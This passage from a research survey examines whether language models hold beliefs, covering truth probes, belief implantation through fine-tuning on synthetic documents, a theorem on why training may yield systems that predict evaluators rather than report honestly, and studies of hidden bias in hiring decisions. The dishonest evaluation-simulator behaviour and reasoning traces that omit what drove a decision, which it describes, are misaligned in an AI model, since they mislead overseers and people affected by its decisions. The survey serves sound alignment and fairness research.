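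Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the model and the probe were. In confabulation, the model confidently gives a wrong answer while the probe is unsure. For example, if the correct answer is "no", the model might give "yes" a probability of 95% while the probe gives "no" 55%. The probe is right, but its output is hardly evidence that the model internally represented the correct answer. In "deception", the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues took that word from earlier work and made no claim about the models' intentions. In the third category, heterogeneity, the probe does better on some questions and the model's own answers do better on others.

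On science exam questions, the probe was right 88.6% of the time and GPT-J's answers were right 84.1% of the time. On yes–no questions from web searches, the figures were 62.5% and 61.8%. Confident contradictions between the two were rare on both sets. They were common only on a set of true and false claims, where the probe was right only 71.0% of the time and GPT-J's answers 50.4%, about what guessing would give. Liu and colleagues used a single prompt wording for each experiment and thought that better wordings probably existed, especially for this set. A poor prompt would explain chance-level answers more simply than an intention to mislead.

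Much of the probes' advantage came from better calibration. When a probe assigned an answer a 70% probability, that answer was right about 70% of the time, but the models' own probabilities often didn't match their accuracy this way. The comparison also favored the probes because they were trained on many labeled examples and the models were not. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on true question–answer pairs, its own answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets.

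Taking a weighted average of the probe's predictions and GPT-J's own answers raised accuracy on the science questions to 90.5%. GPT-J's answers were less accurate than the probe's, so the improvement suggests that the probe didn't capture everything GPT-J represented about the right answers.

GPT2-XL and GPT-J are very old, so their pattern of errors is weak evidence about current models. The use of the term "deception" has also changed. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) counts a wrong answer as ordinary error unless there is separate evidence of an attempt to mislead. It also counts a response as deceptive if the model deliberately arranges true statements to create a false impression. By that definition, a confident disagreement between a probe and a model's answer doesn't establish deception, and a model can deceive without one. Since 2023, researchers have also asked more directly what truth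 probes detect.

### Four standards for a belief representation

A linear truth probe finds a direction in a model's activation space, and statements whose activations lie far along it tend to be true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) ask when such a direction should count as a representation of belief. Economists can learn what people believe by offering them bets, but a language model has no way to spend money it wins, so Herrmann and Levinstein think researchers should look inside the model. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

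The first is accuracy, which means that a probe should usually be right about things the model can be expected to know. Otherwise, the representation it finds wouldn't help explain why the model performs well. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that did well on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on one set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. It stayed low even for probes trained on other negated sentences.

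A probe is coherent if it gives compatible results for related statements, so one that rates both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as true is incoherent. Collin Burns and colleagues tried to guarantee coherence by training a probe, without labels, to give a statement and its opposite probabilities that add up to one. But Herrmann and Levinstein found that this probe was also unreliable when they rephrased sentences with negations.

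Uniformity requires the same probe to work across different subjects. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction for truth sometimes seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. A probe fitted to the positive statements could therefore fail on the negative ones. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as partly a practical requirement. A model might track the truth differently for each subject, but then researchers could not use what they learned about cities to find out what it believed about medicine.

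The last standard is use, meaning the model relies on the representation as it works out what to say. Dai and Fan's last-token probe would fail this standard, because the models seemed not to use the count it found. Use is harder to test for beliefs in general, because a model that aims to inform and one that aims to mislead would both rely on an accurate belief about the capital of France but say different things.

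### What else a truth probe could detect

To train and test a truth probe, researchers need statements known to be true or false. Among these, the true statements are also the ones that are easy to verify online and, in Herrmann and Levinstein's example, the ones most Westerners believe. The probe might have learned to detect any of these three properties.

Common misconceptions can help show whether a probe detects what a model believes, what people commonly say, or what is true. Suppose researchers test a probe on the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If the probe classifies the claim as true, the model may believe it, or the probe may detect what people commonly say. If the probe classifies it as false, the model may disbelieve it, or the probe may have learned to identify correct statements from clues that the model doesn't treat as evidence. Researchers could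 then check whether the model's answers rely on the claim, for instance by asking it to list the structures an astronaut on the Moon could photograph.

In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested all four standards. They trained linear probes on the main stream of activations and on individual attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. Large models showed strong accuracy, and steering along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Probes trained on diverse data found directions that held across subjects, but coherence was only moderate. The results were especially encouraging for individual heads. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that their results support ascribing beliefs to language models on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which identifies a mental state by the role it plays.

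This is better evidence than earlier probes provided, particularly about whether the model uses the representation. But a representation of common opinion might also meet the four standards fairly well. It would be accurate about settled facts, mostly coherent, and applicable to many subjects, and using it would help a model predict what people write. Passing the tests therefore doesn't show whether the probe detects what the model takes to be true or what it expects people to say.

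A statement's position along a truth direction also depends on the text around it. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave four models descriptions of pictures (e.g. "Four children are playing in some water"), each followed by a related claim (e.g. that the children are wet). In one Llama 2 model, a probe assigned an average probability of 0.90 to claims that the description supported and 0.10 to claims that it contradicted. A representation of belief should behave this way, since people also revise their beliefs when they learn something relevant.

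But irrelevant text also affected the probes. When Schouten and colleagues trained the probes on claims without context, an unrelated description or a string of random characters often shifted the output about as much as a relevant description did. When the training data included context, irrelevant text still had roughly 40% to 80% of the effect of relevant text. After instruction-tuning, which trains a model to respond to requests, the later layers of a model called OLMo seemed more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even where they conflicted with the model's own assessment.

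Schouten and colleagues then moved the representation of a premise away from "true" in a larger Llama 2 model. The probe's probability for conclusions that the premise supported fell by up to about ten percentage points, so the probe's direction seems to play some part in inference. But the experiment used the same direction to measure the conclusion, so it doesn't show how much the model's answers would change.

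### Two candidate capitals

If assertions in a prompt affect what a model represents as true, researchers can write prompts that deliberately create a conflict. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt attributes to the BBC the claim that New York is France's capital, then asks which city is the capital. The researchers had models reason about such questions before answering and measured how strongly the activations represented each candidate answer during the reasoning. They avoided truth probes because it is difficult to separate what is correct from what a model takes to be true.

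The researchers use the model to describe its own activations. They save the activation vector for one token at one layer, then run the same model on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x" and replace the vector for "x" with the saved one. They insert the vector at several layers in turn and count the reading as Paris if the model mentions Paris in any of the continuations.

The dominance of a candidate is the share of readings in which it appears:

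BD(*g*, *b*) = [1 / (|*g*| × *L*)] × Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ₗ* ψ(*hᵢₗ*, *b*)

Here *g* is the reasoning trace, |*g*| is its length in tokens, *L* is the number of layers, and *hᵢₗ* is the vector for token *i* at layer *l*. The function ψ is 1 if the candidate *b* appears in the decoded text and 0 if it doesn't. To compare two candidates, the researchers subtract one score from the other:

BDDiff(*g*, *b*₁, *b*₂) = BD(*g*, *b*₁) − BD(*g*, *b*₂)

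Suppose a trace has five tokens and the researchers read two layers, which gives ten readings. If Paris appears in six of them and New York in three, their scores are 0.6 and 0.3, and the difference is +0.3 in favor of Paris. A reading can contain both cities or neither, so the scores don't have to add up to one. In practice, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used only a range of middle and upper layers and left out tokens where they could decode neither candidate.

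The experiment tested Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B on factual questions that each model answered correctly when nothing in the prompt suggested a different answer. The table gives each model's median difference over 300 examples. Positive numbers favor the correct answer.

| What the prompt added | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A warning that the model's memory is unreliable | 0.42 | 0.56 |
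| A neutral mention of the wrong answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, stated as fact | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The wrong answer, credited to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, credited to a reliable source | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The wrong answer, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

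Stating the wrong answer as fact changed the measure much more than just mentioning it, so the measure responds to more than the presence of a word. A reliable source also changed it more than an unreliable one, though only slightly more for Llama. The effects were weaker but in the same directions on a second task, where models had to work out what a pronoun referred to. In both tasks, the measure tended to be positive when a model gave the correct or more plausible answer and negative when it gave the alternative.

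To test for causation, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues took a vector from which they could decode the candidate the model hadn't chosen, and added it repeatedly to the activations during the reasoning. They stopped before the final answer and measured the gap between the model's scores for the two candidates. The gap moved in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, depending on the model, the task and the candidate they strengthened, compared with 50% by chance. An intervention counted as a success even if the answer stayed the same, so these aren't the rates at which models switched from Paris to New York.

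### A belief or a topic

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues define beliefs as representations of concepts that emerge in response to a prompt. On this definition, if they can decode "New York" from a model's activations after a prompt about the capital of France, the model has a belief about that capital. But "New York" only names a city, and a model can represent the city without representing it as the capital of France. Mandelbaum objects to alief on similar grounds, arguing that having the ideas of a bottle and of danger isn't enough to represent the bottle as dangerous.

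The decoded city may only be one the model is considering. Suppose a trace spends four sentences explaining why New York can't be the capital and one concluding that Paris is. The dominance scores might favor New York even though most of the trace is an argument against it. The researchers average over the whole trace so that a brief mention, such as one inside a denial, has little influence, but this wouldn't correct for a long refutation. The match between dominance and final answers suggests that such traces aren't typical. Comparing the scores with the text would help settle this, but Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues leave that for later work.

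*Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* studies how three models distinguish what someone believes from what is true. Swapping the activations for one into questions about the other moved the model's readout 87% to 95% of the way to the swapped-in value. The results tentatively suggest that the models store a value such as "blue" in the same form in both cases and select separately which of the two the question is about. If so, finding "blue" in the activations doesn't show whether the model represents the object as blue or represents someone as believing that it is.

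Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also tested whether models could report these states. They gave a model 30 questions labeled with its own dominance level (low, middle or high) for one candidate, without explaining the labels, then asked it to label new questions. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42% to 48% of the time and Llama 46% to 54%, compared with 33% for guessing. After they injected a representation of the wrong answer, Gemma chose "high" for that answer 47% of the time, up from 17%. The models apparently have some access to what the measure detects, but a model could just as well be reporting how prominent a topic is.

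A better test would require the model to make an inference. Researchers could strengthen the representation of New York during the reasoning and ask on which continent an ambassador to France usually lives. The model should answer "North America" more often if the representation works as a belief about France's capital. If the representation only makes New York a topic, the model might mention the city and still answer "Europe".

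### Implanting a false belief

Tests like these are easier to interpret when researchers know which false claim a model is supposed to believe. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant false facts in models and measured how deeply the models believed them. They define a deep belief as one that affects related tasks and reasoning, survives scrutiny and argument, and is represented internally like genuine knowledge.

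Researchers tested three ways of implanting false facts in language models, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. One false fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers wrote persuasive prompts, edited the model's weights directly, or fine-tuned it on 40,000 synthetic documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that assumed the fact was true. When fine-tuning, they mixed in an equal number of ordinary web texts to keep the model from bringing up the fact in unrelated conversations.

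Direct editing did poorly, much like the edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Prompting and fine-tuning both produced models that used the false fact in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. When the researchers told models that their training had included something false and that they should reason from first principles, fine-tuned models usually kept the implanted belief, while prompted models often gave it up. Fine-tuned models also kept their position through four rounds of debate with another model. A fine-tuned Qwen3-32B didn't consistently give up its false beliefs when it reasoned for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens.

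The results depended on how plausible the false fact was, and Slocum and colleagues tested four kinds:

- events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries
- earlier events, such as a golfer rejecting a move to a rival league
- subtle technical falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane
- blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law

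The blatant falsehoods were the least stable. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. Saying only that the model believed the law, or only that it disbelieved it, would misdescribe one of these behaviors. Egan's account of fragmented belief fits better, since the model seems to use one body of information for calculation and another for criticism.

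Standard truth probes rated most of the implanted claims as true and the corresponding facts as false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. This is evidence that the probes do not simply detect correct statements, because then they would have rated the implanted claims as false. But the probes gave similar results for prompted models, which abandoned the same claims under pressure. The probes may therefore detect what a model is treating as true in the current context, as the work of Schouten and colleagues also suggests. They could also be detecting common opinion, because thousands of documents repeating a claim could make the model expect people to say it.

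Slocum and colleagues then tested whether a stricter probe could detect the implanted falsehoods. They implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model, added 20 facts they had not implanted, and trained a probe to separate true from false. Each time, they tested the probe on a subject left out of its training. It identified most of the false facts but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

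A detectable difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieves the implanted claims. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, and the probe may have detected how unusual the claims seemed. Similarly, a person might remember facts from a sensational documentary differently from facts learned at school and still believe both.

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in a special tag before its document. They wanted the model to believe any new fact in the tag. On simple questions, the share of responses that acted on a new fact without citing the prompt rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. Sutradhar and Roger call this share the belief rate, but say they mean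 only that the model behaves as if it believed the fact.

The measure counts a response as a failure if the answer or the trace names the tag or the prompt as the fact's source. This is a sensible way to find models that are only playing along, but it is possible to believe something and also know where one learned it. For example, a person can believe that the trains are cancelled and say that she read it on a sign. The original model's low score mostly reflects how often it cited the prompt when it went along with a fact.

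Sutradhar and Roger also looked for internal signs of disbelief. They used a refinement of the logit lens to measure how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers while the model answered. These words were prominent when the original model processed a false fact from the tag. In the trained model, they were about as weak for a false fact as for a true one. The trained model doesn't seem to be suppressing a judgment that the fact is false, though it may not be judging the fact at all. Its apparent belief was still less stable under pushback than a belief implanted by fine-tuning on one fact.

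When the researchers then rewarded the model for acting on the fact without citing the tag, its belief rate rose further on several tests. They warn that this training makes the tests harder to trust, since the model may have learned to avoid the words that count against it. The reward depends partly on the trace, so a trace that doesn't mention the tag is no longer good evidence that the model has stopped treating the fact as an instruction.

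### Why rewarding correct answers can't guarantee honesty

In these experiments, the researchers always know which claims are false, but they would most like to know what a model believes when they can't check the answer. The alignment researchers Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named this problem eliciting latent knowledge in 2021. The task is to find a way to train a capable system to report its beliefs honestly, including beliefs about things its developers can't observe.

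Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a broad class of training methods can't guarantee success. They distinguish truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is true. It is honest if it reports whatever the system itself considers most probable. If *y* is the answer to a question about *Y*, and Pr*ₐ* is the probability according to the system's own model of the world, the answer is honest when

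Pr*ₐ*(*Y* = *y* | observations) ≥ Pr*ₐ*(*Y* = *y*′ | observations)

for every alternative *y*′. Suppose a weather system has measurements of rain, wind and temperature and concludes from them that there is a 70% chance that the sun was shining. "Sunny" is then its honest answer, even if the day was cloudy.

Suppose developers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers without making any mistakes during training. A system that reports its own judgment gets full marks, but so does one that predicts what the engineer would say. Their answers differ only later, on code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. The honest system labels that code incorrect, while the other, which Friedl and colleagues call an evaluation simulator, labels it correct.

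Their main theorem generalizes this example. It assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other circumstances, and that the training method does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training. Under these assumptions, the method may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. A second theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict. Every fully capable system will then be an evaluation simulator, because honest answers would sometimes earn less reward.

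The main theorem shows that dishonesty is possible, not that it is likely. A real training method might favor honest systems, perhaps because honesty is simpler to learn, and the theorem would then not apply to it. The proofs also assume an idealized system that responds optimally to every change in its environment, is never mistaken about what it observes, and divides the world into the same variables as its developers. Every system in the proofs has a definite set of probabilities from the start, so the theorems can't help decide whether a language model has beliefs at all.

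Friedl and colleagues' result applies to methods that judge a system only by its behavior, and they suggest also using its internal states for feedback. A truth probe reads internal states, but it has a similar problem because people choose the labels it learns from. On the training statements, "true" and "what people would judge to be true" give the same labels. To look for probes that distinguish the two, researchers could train a model to believe something its human evaluators would reject, on a subject absent from the probe's training. They could then check whether the probe's output matches the model's belief or the evaluators' judgment.

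## Professed fairness and biased decisions

*Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, overwhelmingly disagreed with statements such as "women are bad at managing people". But when the researchers had it invent profiles of a young married couple, Julia and Ben, and suggest who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management, it tended to assign Julia the weddings workshop and Ben the management one. Of the conflicts that researchers have found in models, this one looks most like Juliet's, because the model gives egalitarian answers to direct questions and then makes decisions that don't fit them.

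### Word lists and workshops

GPT-4 did well on the usual tests of bias. Some of these tests include questions about which of two people did something bad, without giving enough information to tell. On 98% of these questions, GPT-4 correctly answered that it couldn't tell.

Bai and colleagues then used two less direct tests. Their Word Association Test adapts the Implicit Association Test for language models. The prompt gives the model a shuffled list of words and tells it to write one of two others, such as "Julia" or "Ben", after each. The score is

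bias = *N*(*s*₁, *X*₁) / [*N*(*s*₁, *X*₁) + *N*(*s*₁, *X*₂)] + *N*(*s*₂, *X*₂) / [*N*(*s*₂, *X*₁) + *N*(*s*₂, *X*₂)] − 1

Here *s*₁ is "Julia", *s*₂ is "Ben", *X*₁ is a set of words about weddings, *X*₂ is a set of words about offices, and *N*(*s*, *X*) is the number of words from *X* that the model paired with *s*. If the model pairs Julia with five wedding words and two office words, and Ben with two wedding words and five office words, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. A score of 1 means every pair fits the stereotype, and −1 means every pair goes against it.

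Across eight models, the test found bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one reply, GPT-4 paired all eight pleasant words with "white" and all eight unpleasant ones with "black". Other researchers have since found similar results with the same method. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked explicitly but mostly paired negative words with "transgender", in both English and Spanish. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, a study of medical topics, reports an average score of 0.38 over 12,000 trials.

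In the second test, the models make a decision about two people, as with Julia and Ben. Their decisions also showed bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, though the bias was weaker. GPT-4 tended to recommend a white candidate for an executive job and a black candidate for a secretarial one. It was less biased when Bai and colleagues asked about one person at a time. For instance, it agreed 91% of the time that a female student should study science.

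To see whether the two tests were related, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 complete both in a single prompt. Each one-point increase in the association score went with about 2.7 times the odds of a discriminatory decision. But GPT-4's list of pairs was already in its context when it made the decision, so it may simply have followed the pattern in that list. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that a lasting association produced both results.

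These experiments recorded no reasoning trace, so they show only a conflict between answers to different questions. The conflict is also weaker than Juliet's, because she asserts that the races are equally intelligent, whereas GPT-4 often only declined to guess about a stranger. A single suggestion that Ben lead the management workshop is consistent with declining to guess, since the prompt requires some suggestion. The conflict appears only across many prompts, because a model that gave no weight to gender should pick Julia for management about half the time.

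When Bai and colleagues asked GPT-4 to check its own responses for bias, it mostly found none. But in *Could you be wrong* (2025), ChatGPT pointed out the bias in its word pairs when a follow-up prompt asked whether it could be wrong. That question hints at a mistake, so the model had a reason to look for one. Still, ChatGPT could recognize the stereotype it had just followed, much as Juliet can know about her own bias.

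### Color or race

*What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), a blog post about an early version of the work by Bai's team, suggests that a model can reject a stereotype in one prompt and follow it in another because fine-tuning changes its responses only to certain kinds of input. Developers train models to respond well to openly sexist or racist questions, but a list of words to label may be too unlike those questions for the training to have much effect.

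*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of Llama 3 70B, one with alignment training (fine-tuning meant to make a model helpful and harmless) and one without. Alignment cut the model's agreement with racist statements from 49.6% to 8.13%. But on association prompts, such as matching "black" and "white" with "wallet" and "revolver", it raised the share of stereotyped answers from 64.1% to 91.4%. An unbiased model would give stereotyped answers about 50% of the time.

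When names such as DeShawn and Jake replaced "black" and "white", the aligned model's figure fell to 38.5%, a slight bias in the other direction. When the prompt made clear that the words meant colors, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with no clarification, so the model seemed to be treating "black" as a color.

Activations from a smaller Llama 3 model support this explanation. Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from the association prompts and inserted them into a question that asked whether a hidden word referred to race or color. The aligned model's activations shifted the answer towards color, while activations for racial names shifted it towards race. When they replaced the activations for "black" and "white" in the association prompts with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white", stereotyped answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

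Sun and colleagues conclude that the aligned model gives biased answers because it doesn't represent the prompt as being about race, so nothing triggers its safety training. If they are right, many of these answers are poor evidence of a hidden belief about black people, since the model isn't representing people when it produces those answers. Their explanation doesn't account for all the results, because 71.2% is well above 50% and the prompts about Julia and Ben are clearly about people.

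### Models playing characters

*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) compared models' answers about social groups with their decisions when playing a member of one. Its main results, from January 2025, are for GPT-4o, now an old model. GPT-4o first described a character from a given group, such as a woman or a conservative, and then played that character in one of four situations, such as deciding whether to evacuate before a possible flood. In the direct test, GPT-4o read that someone had evacuated and chose the person's most likely gender, race or political position from a list that included "unknown".

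Li and colleagues measured disparity as the highest rate of a decision in any group minus the lowest. If 90% of female characters and 60% of male characters evacuated, with non-binary characters in between, the disparity would be 0.30. They tested three kinds of group in four situations, which made 12 cases. GPT-4o showed a significant disparity in one case when asked directly and in 11 when acting. The average disparity was 0.083 when asked directly and 0.549 when acting.

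The large difference is partly due to the design of the tests. In the direct test, GPT-4o could avoid any disparity by choosing "unknown", and Li and colleagues left those answers out of the calculation. The acting test had no such option, and its instructions for writing a character asked how likely that person was to evacuate, so GPT-4o's description largely determined its later decision. When the characters had only a name and a group label, the disparities by gender and race in the flood case were no longer significant.

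A novelist can write a stereotyped character without believing the stereotype, and expecting groups to behave differently is not always prejudice. Li and colleagues found six group differences that were supported by several studies of real people, including that women evacuate more often than men. GPT-4o's characters differed in the same direction in all six. The size of some differences between its characters is harder to defend. When an official body advised against joining a protest, 99 of 100 Asian characters stayed away, while every Black and Native American character joined.

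GPT-4o also gave a reason for each character's decision. Eighty of the reasons for Asian characters mentioned concerns such as personal safety or respect for authority, compared with one of the reasons for black characters. These texts present the stereotype openly, as the character's own values. They are evidence of how GPT-4o portrays people from these groups, but not of whether it would treat a real applicant differently.

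Li and colleagues also report that disparities in acting grew from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, while disparities in direct answers shrank. But GPT-3 had few disparities in acting mainly because most of its characters made the same choice whatever their description, so the growth may simply reflect newer models being better at staying in character.

### Reasoning before answering

Most of these models answered without writing a reasoning trace first. In *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, Apsel and Jones (2026) gave four model families the Word Association Test with and without reasoning. They used 15 stereotypes and ran each test 50 times. The table shows the average scores.

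| Models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

The score fell by more than two-thirds for Claude but did not change significantly for Gemini or Llama. It also fell sharply for OpenAI, but Apsel and Jones compared two different models, GPT-4.1 and o3, so something other than reasoning may explain part of that drop. The Claude result is more informative because they switched reasoning on and off in the same model.

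Reasoning had the largest effect on the stereotypes linking black people with guilt and men with careers. It made almost no difference for skin tone or weight, perhaps because words like "dark" and "thin" have many uses unrelated to people.

Apsel and Jones also tested whether reasoning weakens associations in general. They used words from Hauser and Schwarz's (2022) study of people, *Implicit Bias Reflects the Company That Words Keep*. "Cause" and "restore" are both neutral, but "cause" usually appears near words for bad things, such as damage, and "restore" near words for good things, such as peace. Without reasoning, the models tended to pair "restore" with pleasant words and "cause" with unpleasant ones. Reasoning didn't significantly change this for any of the four model families.

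This suggests that reasoning helps some models apply what they learned in training about stereotypes but doesn't change their other associations. Apsel and Jones can't tell whether these models reason in an egalitarian way from the start or think of the stereotyped answer and then suppress it. Analyzing the traces might have helped, but they didn't do so. For example, if Claude often remarked in its traces that the task looked like a test of bias, its lower score would be weak evidence of how it treats people when it doesn't suspect a test.

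### Hiring decisions with written reasons

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, checked the models' reasoning. They gave models real résumés for information technology jobs, changed only the name and other signs of race and gender, and asked whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt included an instruction against bias, and one version specifically forbade both favoring disadvantaged groups and discriminating against them.

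In simple prompts, the models treated the groups almost equally. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favor of black and female candidates. Written reasoning removed the racial difference in one setting with Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, but the difference returned when the researchers also told the models to be highly selective.

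Karvonen and Marks searched the models' reasoning for mentions of race or gender, by keyword and by having GPT-4o read it, and found none. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, a model trained to reason, in a setting where it chose to interview black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. For 63 résumés, its decision changed with the name at the top, but its reasoning for these decisions never mentioned race or gender.

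In one pair with the same résumé, Claude accepted Tamika Williams and rejected Todd Baker. Both times, it noted that the candidate's experience was mostly in government and the military and that the format could be more polished. It called Williams's skills transferable and described her as "interview-worthy", but concluded that the same background might not put Baker in the top tier.

Neither judgment is unreasonable on its own, and a single pair can't show that race or gender caused the difference. A model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so some of the 63 decisions might have changed even with the same name. Chance would not consistently favor one group, though, so the difference in overall rates shows that the names influenced the decisions. As in the hint experiments, the trace omits something that affected the answer, but here the effect is visible only across many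 decisions.

Karvonen and Marks then tested whether internal representations of race and gender were responsible. For each layer, they found the direction in activation space that best separated prompts about black people from prompts about white people, and did the same for gender. During the hiring task, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the two groups:

*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

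Here *v* is the original activation, *u* is a direction of length one, ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the activation's position along that direction, and *b* is the midpoint. If the average position was 2 for one group and 6 for the other, *b* would be 4, and an activation at 5.5 would move to 4 but otherwise stay the same. Moving activations to the midpoint usually reduced the difference in interview rates to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. It also worked when the only sign of race was membership in an alumni network at a historically black college.

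This is good causal evidence that the models' representations of race and gender affected their decisions. But Karvonen and Marks edited only open-weight models such as Gemma and Mistral, while the reasoning they searched came from Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o, so they didn't examine both the representations and the reasoning of any one model.

The results also don't show that the models believed black or female candidates were better qualified. The directions represent a candidate's race or gender rather than ability, so removing them would eliminate any effect of race or gender, whether it came from a belief about ability, a preference for diversity or something else. Karvonen and Marks did remove the passages about diversity from one company's description, and the difference remained.

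Juliet's reactions nearly all disadvantage black people, but the models' biases go in both directions, which also makes a single hidden belief less plausible. Bai and colleagues found that GPT-4 steered black candidates towards secretarial work, and they report similar biases in GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o favored black candidates in the hiring study. Both patterns conflict with the principle that race should make no difference, but it is hard to find one belief about black people's abilities that would explain both.

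### How far alief applies

Gendler would say that a person with egalitarian convictions and a biased score on the Implicit Association Test has an alief that conflicts with their belief. These models could be described the same way. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, a survey of this research, Lin and Li (2025) instead use "beliefs" for what word-association tests probe inside a model, and "behavior" for its decisions, which often diverge from those beliefs. Gendler distinguishes belief from such associations, so the word means different things in the two accounts.

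The associative part of alief carries over best to language models. They learn from text in which some words regularly occur together, and Hauser and Schwarz say these patterns resemble the associations that implicit tests find in people. For example, African-American names occur near negative words more often than European-American names do. The models' responses also depend on context. A model can show a bias only when given a description of a company, for instance.

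It is less clear whether the responses are automatic. An alief is automatic in contrast to slower reflection, but a model that answers without a trace produces "can't be determined" in the same way that it produces "Ben". A reasoning model allows a comparison, and Claude's lower score with reasoning could be a sign of reflection overriding an alief. However, an alief can persist through reflection, as it does in people who still tremble on the Skywalk after reflecting on its engineering. To look for similar persistence in Claude, researchers would have to check whether the stereotyped pair remained unusually probable in its activations even when Claude wrote the egalitarian one.

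The other parts of alief have no clear equivalent in a language model. None of these studies measured anything like the fear or disgust that accompanies a typical alief. A model also has no muscles to tense, although a word's probability can rise before the model writes it, which is a little like readying a movement.

The human test relies on reaction times, so it can detect an association even in someone who sorts every word correctly. Andric (2025) points out in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* that models have no genuine reaction times, so tests like these measure explicit associations between words. The model chooses the pairs and writes them down. If a person wrote "black" next to every unpleasant word on a questionnaire, we wouldn't call the result implicit. Bai and colleagues also warn against comparing their scores directly with human ones, and say that an indirect test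 doesn't show whether an association is unconscious.

Another reason for caution is that, in Andric's own study of 24 models, scores on a similar test about altruism didn't significantly predict how often the models recommended generous choices. The study could easily have missed a real connection, because it had so few models and many of them scored close to the maximum. But if an association had no effect outside a word list, it would not be much like the aliefs that Gendler uses to explain what people do.

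A defender of the analogy could reply that feelings and muscles are incidental, and that alief should be defined by its functional role. A state would then count as an alief if certain cues trigger it, it pushes the system towards a response, and it keeps doing so even when it conflicts with what the system concludes on reflection. This is reasonable in principle, since many philosophers also define belief by its role. The hiring results fit this definition in some respects, because a name was enough to change the decision, even with explicit instructions against bias.

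The strength of the reply depends on which role we give alief. Albahari's role, speeding up reactions, doesn't fit a language model, because each token passes through the same layers whatever the model associates with it. The broader role leaves out speed, but it also covers the habit that made Opus 4.6 keep writing 48 for the area of a triangle, and perhaps any trained tendency that a model can't easily correct. Attributing the hiring decisions to alief would then add little to attributing them to bias or habit. It would also leave open whether the model believes something about the candidates, since an unconscious belief of the kind Mandelbaum describes could have the same effects.

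## Inferring one belief from many decisions

The hiring studies compared many decisions to find an influence that no single decision revealed. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, by Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder, uses the same kind of comparison to look for a belief. Suppose a model reads the medical profile of a 70-year-old man. In one conversation it estimates the probability that he has chronic kidney disease, in another it decides whether to screen him, and in a third it accepts or declines a bet that he has the disease. If the model has a belief about this patient, the three answers should be consistent.

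Smolin and Wilder treat the belief as a hidden number that each answer reflects only roughly. They infer the number from some of a model's answers and check how well it predicts the others. This approach suits an interpretationist.

### Sixteen questions about each case

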